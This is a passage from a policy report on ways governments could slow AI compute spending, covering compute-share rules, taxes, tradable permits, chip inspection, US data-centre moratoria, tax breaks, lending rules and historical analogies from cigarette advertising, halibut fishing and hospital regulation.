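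Whether total capex falls depends on customer demand. Suppose customers need only 560,000 of the company's million chips. Chips serving customers must make up at least 70% of those in use, so the company can run no more than 800,000, and the other 200,000 sit idle. It would soon stop ordering new ones. If demand is strong, the rule could instead raise capex. The company can get one more chip for capability research only by adding 20 chips in total, so if it wants to move faster, it has a reason to build more data centres.

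The 70/25 split is one of four options in the proposal. The easiest to enforce is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers. Another would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, compared with 60 to 90 days in Amodei's plan. This option would not limit how many chips they could use.

Lifland and colleagues consider the ideal option to be a ceiling on existential risk, set by independent assessors at, for example, 1% a month. Companies could then go faster when they had a strong safety case. But a 1% risk every month adds up to 11% over a year, and such estimates are so subjective that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them.

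### Is the government ready to set shares?

Lifland and colleagues think the US government could order a slowdown today with almost no preparation. Researchers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want something similar, but only once automated AI research has passed a threshold of severe risk. The government would then encourage companies to move chips and staff from the most dangerous research to inference, new applications and safety. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, argue that this will be impossible unless officials first learn more about what happens inside the companies and gain the expertise to respond.

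The case for preparation is stronger when it comes to the law. One reader replied on the AI Futures Project's site that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, and estimated that a new law and its rules would take four to six years. Another reader pointed out that Congress has passed emergency bills within days. Even a law passed that quickly would need auditors, and companies do not yet keep the accounts they would have to check, according to Gan. Anthropic's estimate of its own safety share supports this, since it covers only a single week.

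### Who should give up the chips?

A rule that reserves compute for safety has to take it from other uses. Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research, and tries to determine which yields more safety for each unit of service that customers lose.

The comparison starts from a developer that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If all the extra safety compute comes from customer services at a constant rate, the safety share rises to 14.8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

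Better timing brings the probability of catastrophe down to 51% with the same loss to customers. The developer begins by spending more than a third of its compute on safety research, then reduces the share until it is back at 5% halfway through the growth in capability. Early safety research protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less because the company still has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the same approach brings it down to 14%.

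Taking compute from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time. In Gan's main case, this cuts the danger by 25% more per unit of compute than taking compute from customers. But it also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that become available when the research is finished. Gan finds it better to take the chips from customers if they could eventually use more than about 64% of all compute, and otherwise to take some from research.

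Taking the extra safety compute from capability research is also the better choice if research uses more than 64% of compute to begin with, because each percentage point taken then causes less delay. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. On that basis the extra safety compute should come from research, but the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's true share could be below 64%.

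This gives some support to the AI Futures Project's direction but less to its numbers. Gan limits the delay at any stage of development to 12 months, assuming that a rival would need about a year to catch up. A 5% research share would exceed that limit by causing a 15-month delay.

Gan's result depends on whether the regulator can see what each chip is doing and on how much safety research speeds up capability. If it doesn't speed up capability, a regulator who fixes the shares in advance does almost as well as one who knows how productive safety research will be. If it does, the regulator can end up with a risk several percentage points above the lowest achievable level. Gan treats the total supply of chips as given because companies order so far ahead, but expects that a developer with no use for its freed chips would eventually cut capex by building less.

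### A tax on compute

A tax makes each unit of compute more expensive but lets companies decide how much to use. Economists call it a Pigouvian tax if the rate matches the harm the activity does to others. In the simple contest described earlier, where three companies each spend $200 billion to compete for a prize of $900 billion, a 100% tax on compute would have the same effect on spending as a cap of $100 billion each, but a very different effect on profits.

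| $ billion per company | Spent on compute | Paid to the government | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Cap of 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Tax of 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Permits for 300 in total, sold at auction | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Companies keep the money they save under the cap, whereas the government collects it under the tax. Companies that want relief from competition therefore have good reason to ask for a cap. They would be equally happy with the tax if the government returned the money to them in equal payments, regardless of how much compute each had used.

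A tax reduces total capex, but nobody can be sure by how much. If the prize turned out to be worth $1,800 billion, each company would go back to spending $200 billion on compute despite the tax. The government would have to raise the rate to 300% to bring each company's spending back to $100 billion.

What the government taxes also matters. Bornstein and Bedi describe proposals to tax electricity used in data centres, FLOP, and the tokens that companies sell to users. One proposal would charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to reduce pollution. An H100 with its share of the cooling uses about one kilowatt and rents for about $2 an hour, so the tax would raise the cost of computing by less than 3%, which would hardly slow anyone down.

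A tax on tokens could even speed up frontier research. It would make serving customers less profitable while leaving training untaxed, so some companies would move chips from serving to training. A tax on the FLOP used in training and experiments would discourage frontier research, but auditors would have to separate those FLOP from the rest, as they would under required shares.

The government could spend the revenue on safety research. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) models a related scheme in which AI labs pay a fee when they cooperate, and the fees fund research on making AI behave as intended. The scheme fails if too much of that research also makes AI more capable.

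### Tradable permits

With tradable permits, the government caps the total compute companies may use and requires a permit for each unit. Companies can buy and sell the permits, as fishing boat owners do with catch quotas in some countries, so the compute goes to those who will pay most for it.

The most detailed proposal for AI has a different aim. Bornstein and Bedi want companies to run their models more efficiently, so that AI pollutes less and small developers can compete. Their scheme covers only inference, because they consider a cap on all computation too harsh on research. Each company would receive free permits according to

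permits = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

Output is the number of FLOP the company uses for inference. The benchmark is the energy that a reasonably efficient company needs per FLOP, so a company that uses less has permits left over to sell. The assistance factor lets the government reward or penalise particular companies.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company would use less compute under this system. They assume that extra FLOP make a model better at a diminishing rate: if a company uses *x* FLOP, the remaining error is 1/*x*^*k*. Each FLOP costs *a*. The company minimises the sum of its error and its costs, so without permits it chooses

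*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k* + 1)).

If permits trade at a price of *b* per FLOP, it chooses

*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1)).

The second figure is always smaller. If *k* is 1 and a permit costs as much as the FLOP itself, the company uses 29% less compute. The formula doesn't include the number of free permits, because a company that uses a free permit gives up the chance to sell it. More free permits make the company richer but don't change how much compute it uses.

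The proof assumes that each company's free allocation is fixed, but under the scheme the allocation grows with the company's output. With an assistance factor of one, a company as efficient as the benchmark would get a new permit for every permit it used, so permits would add nothing to its costs and it would compute as much as before. A more efficient company would get more permits than it needed and could profit by computing more. Basing the allocation on average output over past years, as the European carbon market does, would delay this effect but not remove it.

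The proof also considers a single company with no rivals and a fixed price, so it has little bearing on companies that buy compute mainly to keep up with one another. Because the scheme doesn't cover training, companies could respond by moving chips from serving customers to research. The scheme might reduce spending on inference, but it would not cap total capex and could make the frontier advance faster.

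Under *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, countries would cap their total production of compute and robots, auction permits to build them, and let companies trade those permits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) likens this to a tax on capital, with the proceeds going to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". Because companies would have to buy permits before building, the charge would be harder to evade than a tax on existing data centres.

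Of the designs considered here, this one restrains capex most directly, because nobody may build beyond the ceiling. It restrains frontier research less, because a frontier company could outbid everyone else for permits and use the chips for training. A rich company might even buy permits it didn't need, just to keep them from a rival. A government mainly worried about loss of control would have to combine the ceiling with a limit on research.

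### What inspectors would need to see

Inspectors enforcing a ceiling on total compute have to know where the chips are. To enforce required shares, they also have to know what each chip is doing.

| Source of information | What it would show | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | Who owns each AI chip and where it is | An unofficial count by Epoch AI |
| Reports from cloud providers | Who rents large amounts of compute, and whether for training or inference | The providers' own records |
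| Notices from developers | The size of a training run | A legal duty in the EU above 10^25 FLOP |
| Auditors inside companies | How a company divides its compute | Voluntary access for evaluators such as METR |

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight sets of proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations and five include reports on how owners use their compute, but only two would cap chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into controlling the chips that inspectors know about, tracking new ones, and finding any that are hidden.

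They think inspectors could reliably control known chips. Inspectors could combine cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of part of a declared computation to see whether the result matches. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power. Inspectors could also control new chips as long as so few factories can make them, by recording each chip from manufacture to installation.

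Hidden chips are the weak point of such limits. Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings housing the chips for only 15% of the total. It looked only for large, visible sites, so a government with access to sales records and informants could find more. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones are hard to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

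A site of that size could complete the example run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in just under a year. If training efficiency tripled annually, two years later the same site could produce an equally capable model in less than six weeks. Lowering the cap to keep pace with better methods would mean that inspectors had to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics chips, and they consider only technical feasibility, not whether governments or companies would agree.

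Hidden data centres matter less for a purely domestic rule, because the leading American companies are well known and several publish accounts and report their spending to investors. According to research that Gan cites, their cloud suppliers can tell training from inference. But invoices and power meters cannot show whether an internal experiment is meant to make a model safer or more capable. To find out, somebody has to examine the work or, as Lifland and colleagues propose, make the company publish it.

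Auditors could do this only if companies could not shut them out. Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily, and readers of the AI Futures Project's proposal objected that a company could withdraw such access just when an audit threatened to delay its training. Bank examiners don't have this problem because the law entitles them to enter a bank without its consent.

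## Can governments slow spending through building permits, electricity and finance?

A large data centre needs permits, electricity and, increasingly, borrowed money. Governments already regulate all three, so they can slow construction without passing a law about AI or auditing AI laboratories. Several American states and European countries have restricted data centres, mostly over concerns about electricity bills, water and noise.

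### The halts so far

People often confuse two New York measures. On 4 June 2026 the legislature passed a bill for a one-year halt to state permits for new data centres with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul instead issued an executive order on 14 July, which covers only sites of 50 megawatts or more and only permits from the state's environmental agency. The order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), though most reports call it a one-year halt. It lasts until the state finishes an environmental review, which Hochul expects to take about a year.

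Texas also had two halts, and only one has clearly ended. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking to join the main state grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, then stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits. The agency was issuing them again by 16 November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its pause on connections. Gina Hinojosa, who becomes governor in January, has promised a new moratorium until the legislature passes stricter rules.

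| Measure | Date in 2026 | Size limit | Legal form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | April | Over 20 MW | Bill for an 18-month halt | Vetoed |
| Monterey Park, California | 3 June | None | Permanent ban by local vote | Approved with 88% support |
| New York legislature | 4 June | 20 MW or more | Bill for a one-year halt | Unsigned when the governor issued her order |
| New York governor | 14 July | 50 MW or more | Executive order | No fixed end date |
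| Texas grid | 3 August | 75 MW or more | Governor's directive | No public sign of an end by late November |
| Texas permits | 21 September | None | Governor's directive | Ended in mid-November |

Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed the bill because lawmakers refused to exempt a project in the town of Jay, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Local governments have gone further than most states. By August, more than 100 had passed bans or restrictions, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

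Even the official halts had gaps. Environmental groups noticed in October that some Texas construction permits for data centres were still going through, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The permitting agency then closed its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper. The grid pause may also not cover sites that generate all their own power or about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

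### How much construction have they stopped?

Press reports have put the value of US projects stalled in early 2026 at nearly $200 billion. About $130 billion of that comes from *Q1 2026*, a report by Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition. The report counted at least 75 projects blocked or delayed between January and March. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* gives a total of at least $156 billion for all of 2025.

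These totals combine projects that developers have abandoned with projects that may open a few months late. The group's first count, for May 2024 to March 2025, separated them into $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. If the proportions were the same in early 2026, which nobody has shown, only about $37 billion of the $130 billion was blocked.

A project that one authority blocks may also go ahead under another. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data centre that would have used the city's water. The developer switched to a cooling system that needs much less water and kept the same site, under the county's jurisdiction. Anyone counting blocked projects would have to follow each developer for years to find out how much construction was cancelled rather than moved.

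Many projects would have been late anyway. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated in April that about half of the data centres planned for 2026 would miss their dates, according to KSST Radio's *Half of Planned U.S. Data Centers for 2026 Delayed or Canceled* (2026). Only a third of those projects had started construction. The causes of delay included local opposition and trouble with grid connections and supplies.

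After November's state elections, the market-intelligence company Cleanview listed nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause on data centers (*Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*). These states have 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, or 41% of the national total. The pledges mostly concern new construction, so the 56.7 gigawatts already under construction nationwide are less likely to be affected.

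The likely delay is far smaller than 41%. Rystad Energy, an energy research firm, forecasts in *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) that developers will add 121 gigawatts between 2027 and 2030. If Hinojosa's moratorium lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027, about 3 gigawatts, or 2.5% of the total, will be late. If the pauses last another year, the country will have 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177. Developers would need three to four months to build the missing 7 gigawatts at the pace Rystad expects for 2029 and 2030. Most of the delayed capacity would still open by the end of 2030.

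Cleanview's figure is much larger because it covers everything developers have announced, and they announce far more than they build. By August, pending requests to join the Texas grid totaled more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the state's record demand. Rystad gives speculative projects little or no weight, and finds that only 16% of the capacity it expects still needs approval.

Rystad's estimate assumes that officials will need only about two months to issue approvals once a halt ends. If they need six to eight months, the Texas moratorium delays about 7 gigawatts instead of 3. Slow construction delays even more, already pushing nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

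New York's halt matters mainly for its effect on future capacity. *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026) quotes Cleanview figures showing that the state has 205 megawatts of large data centres in operation, against 7,036 in Texas and 17,378 in Virginia. But developers plan another 9,797 megawatts in New York, so a long halt could stop the state from becoming a large market.

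### Did the building move elsewhere?

Dublin and Amsterdam restricted data centres years before the American states did. In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator tightened the rules for joining the grid. The grid operator, EirGrid, then indicated that it would not connect new data centres around Dublin until about 2028. Few developers could build without a connection, even though no statute banned new data centres.

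Data centres that already had contracts kept growing. The share of Ireland's metered electricity used by all data centres rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the country's statistics office. Data centre consumption grew by 31% in 2022, 20% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. This gradual slowdown is consistent with the restriction taking effect only as the contracted sites filled up. A government that tried to slow AI by copying Dublin's approach might wait several years for a result.

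Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centres in July 2019. A year later they resumed approvals within designated zones and under a limit on total power. In 2022 the national government barred new sites that covered more than 10 hectares and used at least 70 megawatts, except in two northern areas where Google and Microsoft already had campuses. The rule directed the largest sites to those areas without limiting their growth there. Denmark's grid operator, Energinet, paused new connection agreements in 2026, too recently for the effects to be clear.

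Neither city provides a clean measure of leakage. Newer data-centre markets such as Milan and Madrid expanded in the same years, but some of that building would have happened anyway because demand for computing was rising across Europe.

Leakage is probably a bigger problem for frontier training than it was in Dublin. Many companies want their cloud servers close to users and to the main internet exchanges, because distance slows every response. A training run has no users waiting for responses, so a developer can put the chips wherever power is cheap. A halt in one city could hold back ordinary cloud computing while frontier training moved to another state.

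American developers blocked in one place have plenty of others to build in. Cleanview notes that candidates who supported moratoria lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama, and asks whether developers will go there, or to Utah and West Virginia. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of the industry, warns in *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* that a city's moratorium may push construction into an adjacent area with weaker protections. A federal halt would prevent both kinds of move. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for one in March 2026, but most Democrats in Congress had not taken up the idea by July, according to Long and Webb's *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (2026).

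### Why is this a blunt way to pace AI?

Officials imposed these halts for reasons other than controlling the pace of AI. The Texas audit treated AI, cryptocurrency mining and cloud storage alike. Hochul's order cites the grid, water, air quality and household bills, according to National Law Review's *People vs. Machines II* (2026). Much of her case disappears once a developer brings its own power supply and pays for its grid connection, even if the models it trains are dangerous.

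Size limits don't separate frontier training from other work either. New York's order would stop a 60-megawatt data centre that only stored photographs, but not a 49-megawatt site, which falls just below the limit and could run about 49,000 H100 chips at roughly a kilowatt each. That site could finish the previous section's example training run in 71 days, and the resulting model would exceed the compute threshold in the state's AI law.

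Existing sites can also do more computing without using more electricity. If a new generation of chips performs twice as many operations per watt, a company that replaces its old chips doubles its computing power in the same building and with the same grid connection. It may not need a new permit from the authority that halted construction.

State halts also affect competitors unevenly. Cleanview finds that all of OpenAI's planned projects are in states whose new governor backed a pause. A patchwork of state halts is therefore more like one company holding back alone than a rule that applies to every company. It eases competitive pressure only if it happens to delay all companies by about the same amount.

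Many developers plan to avoid the grid by burning gas on site. In the nine states on Cleanview's list, 56.1 gigawatts of planned capacity include on-site gas plants. A site with no grid connection would generally fall outside ERCOT's connection process, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). But its gas plant would still need an air permit, which the Texas permit pause also covered. A state that wants to stop such projects therefore has to control permits as well as grid connections.

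Charges for grid capacity may outlast the moratoria. Virginia will require data centres that sign contracts from January to commit for 14 years and put up as much as $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt, according to Rystad. A one-gigawatt site would need up to $1.5 billion in collateral, which is at most 5% of the $30 billion it would cost to fill the site with a million chips at $30,000 each. A frontier company with firm plans can afford that, but a speculator who hopes to find a tenant later may not be able to, and Rystad expects the rules to burden speculative projects most. The rules therefore help to prevent empty data centres but do much less to slow frontier companies.

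### Tax breaks for building

While some officials restrict data centres, American tax law rewards companies for equipping them. A federal law of July 2025 permanently allows companies to deduct the full cost of most equipment, including AI chips, in the year they start using it, instead of spreading the deduction over six tax years.

Suppose a profitable company buys $10 billion of chips and pays the 21% federal corporate tax. Deducting the full price in the first year saves it $2.1 billion that year. Under the standard schedule, it would save $420 million that year and the rest later. The total saving is the same, but the company gets the money sooner. At a discount rate of 8% a year, that is worth about $260 million, or 2.6% of the price of the chips. The company can also deduct interest, within limits, which makes borrowing for the purchase more attractive.

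State exemptions can be worth more. A 6% sales tax on the same chips would come to $600 million, or about $470 million after the company deducted it from its taxable profit. Electricity Forum's *States Move to Restrict Data Center Growth* counts at least 38 states with tax incentives for data centres. Some legislators and governors have begun to oppose them. Maine barred data centres from state business incentives soon after Mills vetoed the moratorium (McGuireWoods, 2026). Hochul wants to repeal New York's sales-tax exemption (CoStar, *New York becomes first state to pause new data center development*), and Governor Wes Moore plans to do the same in Maryland (Krishnan, 2026, *Maryland Joins Virginia in Tightening Data Center Rules With New Accountability Framework*).

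Ending both kinds of tax break would have a modest effect, raising the cost of the chips by about 7%. In the earlier three-company contest, a 7% rise in the cost of all compute would cut each company's purchases from $200 billion to about $186 billion. If a single state repealed its exemption, companies would mostly build in another state instead, since states compete for data centres. Of the two tax breaks, only the federal deduction applies wherever in the country a company builds.

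The federal deduction also helps profitable companies more, because a developer with no taxable profit can't use it immediately. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can use it right away, and they own many of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. Repealing the deduction would first raise these cloud suppliers' costs, and they might pass the increase on in higher rents.

### Can regulators make lenders more cautious?

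As companies borrowed more to pay for AI, the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, began to warn about the debt, but neither set a limit on the lending. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. In January 2026 the BIS described a shift from paying for AI out of cash flow to borrowing. It estimated that private credit to AI companies, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion. These funds charged AI companies about the same interest as other borrowers, even though shareholders were betting on extraordinary growth. The BIS suggested that either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders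 were expecting too much.

A bank supervisor could make such loans more expensive by requiring banks to fund more of them with shareholders' money, which costs more than deposits. Under the basic international standard, a bank needs at least $80 million of capital for a $1 billion loan to an ordinary company without a credit rating. A regulator could raise that by half, to $120 million, as American rules already do for some risky property loans. If shareholders' money costs ten percentage points more a year than deposits, the extra $40 million would cost the bank $4 million a year, and the bank would need to raise the borrower's interest rate by 0.4 percentage points to cover it. That could stop a marginal project but would do little to discourage a company that expects to win a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

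Borrowers could also turn to lenders outside the banking system. In 2013 American regulators told banks to be more careful about lending to heavily indebted companies. *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2017), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that banks cut this lending and other lenders took over part of it. Those lenders also borrowed more from banks, so some of the risk returned to the banks. Two of the main bank regulators withdrew the 2013 guidance in December 2025.

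AI borrowers could easily make the same move. Private credit funds already lend to them, and the largest companies can sell bonds directly to investors. Tighter bank rules would hit smaller data-centre builders hardest, because they have weaker credit and depend more on loans. A company like Alphabet could keep building and might gain customers from builders that had to stop.

Disclosure rules would show investors more of the risk and let them decide whether to fund the spending. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture to build a $27 billion data-centre campus in Louisiana. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of it and Meta leases the site, which keeps much of the borrowing off Meta's balance sheet. Regulators could require companies to list leases like this one, and any related guarantees, alongside their ordinary debt, and to say how long they expect their chips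 to remain useful.

Anthropic's stock-market listing suggests that disclosure alone would not slow spending much. Investors bought the shares even though the prospectus disclosed the scale of the company's computing commitments. They may have judged the risk of those commitments correctly. And because investors care about their own losses, they have little reason to charge a company more for capital when its models could endanger other people.

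Governments can also decline to subsidise AI infrastructure or the debt that finances it. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the US government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. On $10 billion of qualifying equipment, the credit would be worth $3.5 billion, more than ten times the benefit of the immediate deduction. In November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could lower the cost of borrowing to buy chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and Altman said OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout.

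A government can refuse to guarantee loans without creating a new agency or inspecting data centres. Without a guarantee, a borrower with $100 billion of debt pays an extra $1 billion a year for each percentage point the guarantee would have taken off its interest rate. But the refusal works only if lenders believe the government won't rescue the borrower later. A government that treats AI as essential to its rivalry with China might not let a leading developer fail, and lenders who expect a rescue will keep lending at low rates whatever officials have promised.

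## What happened when law limited competitive spending in other industries?

American cigarette companies, Pacific halibut boats and American hospitals all spent heavily to keep up with their competitors until a law limited some of the spending. Only some of these laws saved the competitors money, as all of them should have if a common rule relieves competitors of pressure. The result depended mostly on what the competitors could still buy under the law.

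### Cigarettes leave television

US cigarette companies spent about $361 million on advertising and promotion in 1970, according to the Federal Trade Commission. About $217 million of that went on television and radio. Much of this money probably did nothing for the industry as a whole. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999), a statistical analysis of the industry, found that advertising had no significant effect on demand for cigarettes, but that before 1971 it made the companies compete harder. This resembles the contest for a fixed prize described earlier.

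Broadcast advertising had another drawback for cigarette companies after 1967, when the Federal Communications Commission ruled that stations carrying cigarette commercials must also give time to the case against smoking. Stations ran roughly one free anti-smoking message for every three cigarette commercials. Between 1967 and 1970 the number of cigarettes smoked per American adult fell by about 7%.

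In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that cigarette companies would stop advertising on television and radio by September 1970 if Congress protected them from antitrust law. Any company that stopped alone would have lost its audience to its rivals, and an agreement to stop together might have been illegal. AI companies gave much the same reason when they asked for an antitrust exemption in 2026. In the cigarette case, Congress chose instead to ban the commercials from 2 January 1971, so the companies no longer needed an agreement.

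Total advertising and promotion fell 30% in 1971, to about $252 million. The companies stopped spending $217 million on broadcasting but raised their other spending by about $108 million, offsetting half the cut within a year. Much of the increase went to newspapers, magazines and billboards. By 1975 the total had reached $491 million, about the same as in 1970 after inflation. By 1980 it was $1.24 billion, over 60% more than in 1970 in real terms. The early and late figures may not be strictly comparable, but they show little sign of a lasting cut.

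The companies may still have gained from the ban. *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991) compared several signs of competition before and after the ban and found that the industry had become less competitive because of it and that profits had risen. A newcomer could no longer introduce a brand to the whole country on television, and the six companies that dominated the market in 1970 still dominated it ten years later. But they kept taking customers from one another without commercials, and Marlboro overtook Winston as the best-selling American brand in the mid-1970s.

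Evidence from the stock market is less clear. Mitchell and Mulherin (1988), in *Finessing the political system*, concluded from an event study that the ban benefited the industry. An event study compares a company's share price with the rest of the market when news about a law arrives. Johnson and colleagues (1991) and Lamdin (1999) used the same method and found no gain for shareholders. The disagreement is not surprising, because the ban took about two years to get through the regulators and Congress. Investors could have changed their minds on many days during that time, and the result depends on which days the researcher picks.

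Even if profits did rise, the money saved on advertising may not be the reason. The free anti-smoking messages went off the air along with the cigarette commercials, since stations no longer had anything to balance. Eight years after the ban, the political scientist Doron called it "one of the neater examples of industry's using regulation for its own purposes". Smoking per adult rose by about 4% between 1970 and 1973, and an early study by Hamilton, reviewed in Johnson's *Cigarette Advertising and Public Policy* (1988), found that the ban did not significantly reduce total demand. Because the commercials and the anti-smoking messages ended together, researchers can't cleanly separate any profit due to lower spending from any due to less criticism.

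Tremblay and Tremblay argue in *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking* that the ban did reduce smoking, but through higher prices. With less competition, the companies could charge more, which deterred some smokers. On that account, the ban benefited public health and the companies, while smokers who kept buying cigarettes paid more.

An AI law could contain a similar bundle. Anthropic's October draft bill combined a federal power to block dangerous models with relief from state rules. A rise in AI companies' profits after such a law would not prove that the limits had spared them a costly race.

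### Halibut boats race the calendar

An international commission limits the catch of Pacific halibut off the coasts of Alaska and British Columbia. For most of the twentieth century, regulators opened the season on a set date and closed it when the fleet had caught the limit. This protected the fish but gave every boat owner a reason to fish faster than the others.

Suppose 100 identical boats share a catch worth $50 million, and each brings in $500,000. One owner spends $100,000 on equipment that lets her boat catch fish twice as fast. Her share rises to 2/101 of the catch, worth about $990,000. Once the other 99 owners have bought the same equipment, each boat brings in $500,000 again, but every owner has spent $100,000 and the season is half as long.

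Canada first tried to stop this by allowing only 435 licensed boats to fish for halibut in British Columbia from 1979. The season there still shrank from 65 days in 1980 to six in 1990. Owners added crew, lines and hooks to the boats they had. A limit on boats also couldn't stop the whole fleet from switching in the early 1980s to circle hooks, which caught about twice as many halibut as the old J-shaped ones.

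The Canadian government froze the number of salmon boats in 1969, and owners replaced small boats with large ones. When it then limited tonnage, they bought better engines, nets and electronics. Alaska limited boats in its Bristol Bay salmon fishery to 32 feet, and owners built them wider and deeper. Owners who can catch more fish by spending more will spend on whatever the rule does not limit, which is often a worse investment than the one the rule prevented. A wide 32-foot boat, for example, costs more to run than a longer, narrower one with the same hold capacity.

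Individual quotas removed the reason to race, because each holder received a percentage of the annual limit and could catch it at any time in a long season. In the example, a boat with a 1% quota brings in $500,000 whether it fishes fast or slowly, so the $100,000 of equipment is worth buying only if it saves more than that in fuel, wages and other costs. British Columbia introduced quotas in 1991, and the season went from six days to about seven months in the first year. Boats could deliver fresh fish for much of the year instead of filling freezers in a week, so buyers were willing to pay more.

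Alaska followed with halibut quotas in 1995. In the years before, thousands of boats had caught the entire limit in a few openings of about a day each. Afterwards the season lasted roughly eight months. *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish* reports that the number of halibut vessels fell from 2,057 to 1,090 by 2010, and the number of people holding quota from 4,829 to 2,772. The smaller fleet still landed 99% of the 2010 limit, worth $193 million, so about half the original boats had not been needed to catch the fish. The number of vessels catching sablefish, a deep-water species that came under quotas at the same time, fell from 616 to 363. These figures count boats, so they don't show how much owners spent on each one that remained.

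The fleet would probably have shrunk further if the rules had allowed it. Knapp's *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* describes restrictions on transfers meant to protect coastal towns and leave room for new entrants. With some exceptions, owners had to be on board while their quota was fished. Alaska accepted some extra cost to keep more people in the fishery.

Much of the competition shifted from catching fish to buying quota. The government gave away the original shares according to each vessel's landings between 1984 and 1990, and a few hundred people received much of the total. Anyone who wanted to start fishing later had to buy quota from them. Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski, in *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota*, conclude from the programme's first twenty years that it created winners and losers,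 including between generations. Ending the race to fish produced savings, but a large part of them went to people who had fished during the qualifying years.

The fishery's managers approved the programme in late 1991 and based shares on landings in years that were already over, so nobody could earn a larger share after the decision. If boat owners had expected landings in 1993 to count, they would have fished harder that year. A government that handed out compute permits according to past use would also have to choose years that were already over, or its announcement would set off a rush to buy chips.

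### Hospitals and certificates of need

In the 1960s and 1970s American hospitals had little reason to economise. Insurers and the government generally paid whatever care had cost the hospital, and in 1980 patients paid only 9% of hospital bills themselves. Hospitals competed mainly for doctors, who decided where to send patients and liked modern equipment. Tax-exempt bonds made borrowing cheap. *Health Planning* (Potetz, 1982), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, identifies these as the main causes of overinvestment (more capacity than patients needed), which economists called a medical arms race.

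Potetz cites an estimate that an unused hospital bed cost between 20% and 65% as much as an occupied one. Hospitals also tended to fill extra beds, so 10% more beds per person led to about 4% more hospital use.

New York began restricting hospital construction in 1964. Under a certificate-of-need law, a hospital must persuade a state agency that the community needs a project before it can build. Twenty-four states had passed such laws by 1974, when Congress required the rest to do the same or lose federal health funds. By 1982 only Louisiana had no programme. Federal rules at the time called for review of capital projects above $600,000, equipment above $400,000 and new services costing at least $250,000 a year to run.

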